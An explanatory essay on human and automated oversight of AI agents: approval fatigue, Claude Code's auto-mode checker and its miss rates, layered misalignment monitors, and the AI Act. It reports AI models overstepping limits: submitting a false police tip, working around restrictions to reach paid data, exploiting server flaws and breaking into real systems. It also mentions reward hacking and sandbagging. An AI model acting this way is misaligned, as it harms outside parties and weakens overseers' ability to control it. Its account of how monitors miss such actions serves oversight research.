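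Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds for 45 minutes, or 270 in all. An analyst who spent 15 seconds checking each action would need about 67 minutes, longer than the agent took. With four agents running at once, the analyst would have 2.5 seconds per action. Even if only one action in a thousand does damage, a run of 270 has about a 24 percent chance of including at least one damaging action.

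Actions that look acceptable one at a time can also add up to harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked for them. By the end of the month, the business had lost money. A supervisor who approved each discount as a small favor to a customer would have missed the problem.

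People may also accept work that they could not have produced themselves. Our analyst can count 20 claims by hand but may not be able to tell whether the program handles personal data safely. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, but says it does not yet have a full answer.

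Software is a relatively easy case, because people can run a program and test it before they release it. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Someone who uses an agent because they lack that expertise can still operate it, but does not meet the knowledge condition for supervising it.

### How often people approve and interrupt

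Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Users can also approve everything automatically, and can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic found that both habits become more common with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
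| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs redirecting.

This is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with supervision. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19 percent came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Most of these are an operator's reasons for interrupting. An analyst who stops the agent to explain how to count two incomes, for example, isn't watching for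 risks, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

The increase may also have other causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings lead beginners to approve each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

People seem to be less involved where the work is more complex. Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who build on its models, Claude classified 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a human, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a human when none was involved. But some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

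The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. This helps when the agent is uncertain, but an agent that mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one has no reason to ask.

The clearest sign of trouble is Anthropic's report that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts and stop paying close attention after a while, which it calls "approval fatigue". The number alone doesn't prove that people approve without thinking, since most of the actions were presumably fine. It matters more whether people reject the right 7 percent. To find out, researchers would need to plant errors or have a record of how each action turned out. Neither of Anthropic's two reports says how often human approvers catch bad actions.

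### Handing the approvals to a machine

Claude Code's "auto mode" gives the job of approving actions to a second AI model, whose error rate has been measured. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. The second model checks the rest before they take effect.

Anthropic tested this checker on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

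In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the checker would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. When one person holds both roles, careless operating therefore also weakens supervision, because the checker relies on that person's instructions to judge what they want.

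The checker does have one advantage over the user, who reads the agent's explanations all day. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not those explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a risky step is safe.

Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode also leaves some of the supervision to the user. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and hands the decision to the user. By then, the user may have spent an hour on something else and have to work out what the agent has been doing.

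### Separate supervisors inside AI companies

AI companies also have people and systems that monitor agents that other staff run. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers. Probes look for warning signs inside the model, and another model reviews the agent's behaviour. An investigative agent and a further automated investigation examine that behaviour more closely. Human responders come last and can intervene before an incident escalates.

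An OpenAI employee who directs an agent can still supervise it on the spot, but isn't its only supervisor. Baum and Laux recommend a similar arrangement when one person holds both roles, with independent people at a higher layer. The monitors can also compare many employees' agents, which no single employee can do.

The human responders depend heavily on the automated layers that select their cases. If those layers miss a problem, the responders will probably never see it, just as the two-person crews in the automation experiments missed problems that their shared aid failed to report. OpenAI tries to find such gaps by testing the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, much as seeded errors test a person, and by auditing current internal traffic.

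False alarms are another difficulty. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models read other agents' logs. The models caught about 98 percent of "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, but they also raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

By this count, 40 percent of the flags were right, better than the careful operator's 25 percent in the example of 10,000 decisions. But a human reviewer would need 833 hours to check 5,000 flags at ten minutes each. The models did worse at spotting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, catching 71 to 81 percent of cases, all of them artificial.

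A benefits office can't build a monitoring system like OpenAI's, but it could send its agents' logs to a colleague outside the project and use an automated checker to pick out the ones worth reading.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

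Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some incidents, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

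It is hard to say who was operating the model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was supposed to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Somebody at Anthropic presumably set up the test and was the operator in that sense, but didn't choose the website or the task.

Fortune doesn't report who was supervising, whether anyone was watching at the time, or when Anthropic first noticed the tip. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. A safeguard at the receiving end had therefore stopped the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

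Earlier incidents show more clearly how a company discovers such things. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems after a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts uncovered three of these incidents. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts the search had missed. Staff identified those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

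Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. A person reading one of them every minute would need about 77 working years, so a supervisor at this scale has to rely on automation. But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and may share some of their blind spots.

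In the hacking cases, the supervision that worked was systemic. It revealed what had happened and can help prevent a repeat, but it came too late to protect the companies whose systems the models had entered. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had chosen not to deploy one function, live internet access, which it switched off for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

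### Whether Article 14 suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without humans. The approach depends on a system having clear boundaries when it goes into use, fairly stable risks, and clearly separate responsibilities for the people involved. All three conditions are harder to meet when an agent chooses its own tools and next steps.

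Of the abilities Article 14 lists, stopping an agent is usually easy, but understanding what it has done in time to stop it is much harder. The timing matters because nobody can reverse an email that a claimant has already read.

The argument has limits. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many aren't high-risk, so Article 14 may not apply to the analyst's coding agent. It would apply to an agent that sifts job applicants, but it requires oversight abilities that are "appropriate and proportionate", not a person's approval of every step. A deployer could probably comply by slowing the agent down and giving it less access, though the agent would then save less time.

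Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because these would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. AESIA usually recommends that people approve every action for high-risk systems. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, and its evidence comes mostly from software, where people can undo many mistakes. But AESIA's advice would leave the analyst with 270 actions to approve in 45 minutes, and few people would read them all.

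A compromise is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's data on outside developers, about 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible. If that share held for the analyst's agent, a run of 270 actions would need about two approvals, and the analyst could give each proper attention. The share would be higher for an agent that writes to claimants, and somebody still has to identify the irreversible actions correctly.

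### Setting limits in advance

Baum and Laux expect that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to correct them as they go. They suggest that people can still set limits beforehand, which they call "anticipatory" involvement. The supervisor then asks whether the range of decisions open to the agent is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. For the analyst, this means giving the agent a copy of the data and no access to the live database.

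The limits have to suit a particular use and stay open to revision. Someone still has to be ready to step in, because limits alone don't amount to oversight. Baum and Laux are still developing the idea and offer no test of it.

The police tip shows the main weakness of a list of forbidden actions, which is that whoever writes it has to think of everything that could go wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. An agent on randomly chosen websites will meet situations that nobody thought of.

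A list of permitted actions is safer, because the agent has to stop and ask about anything that isn't on it. If the test had allowed Claude only to read pages, the tip would have broken the rules. But the agent also interrupts more often, which brings back approval fatigue.

An agent may also work around a limit. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Technical barriers are harder to get around than written instructions, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in closed-off environments during research. But barriers can fail too. In the four hacking incidents, staff wrongly believed that the models had no internet access. Somebody therefore has to test the limits before relying on them, and read the logs afterwards.

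The person directing the agent is badly placed to set its outer limits, because every restriction slows their own work. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users had granted blanket permissions for convenience. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these so that the most dangerous commands reach the checker. An employer could apply the same idea by having someone outside the project set the outer limits. The analyst could tighten them but would need that person's agreement to loosen them.
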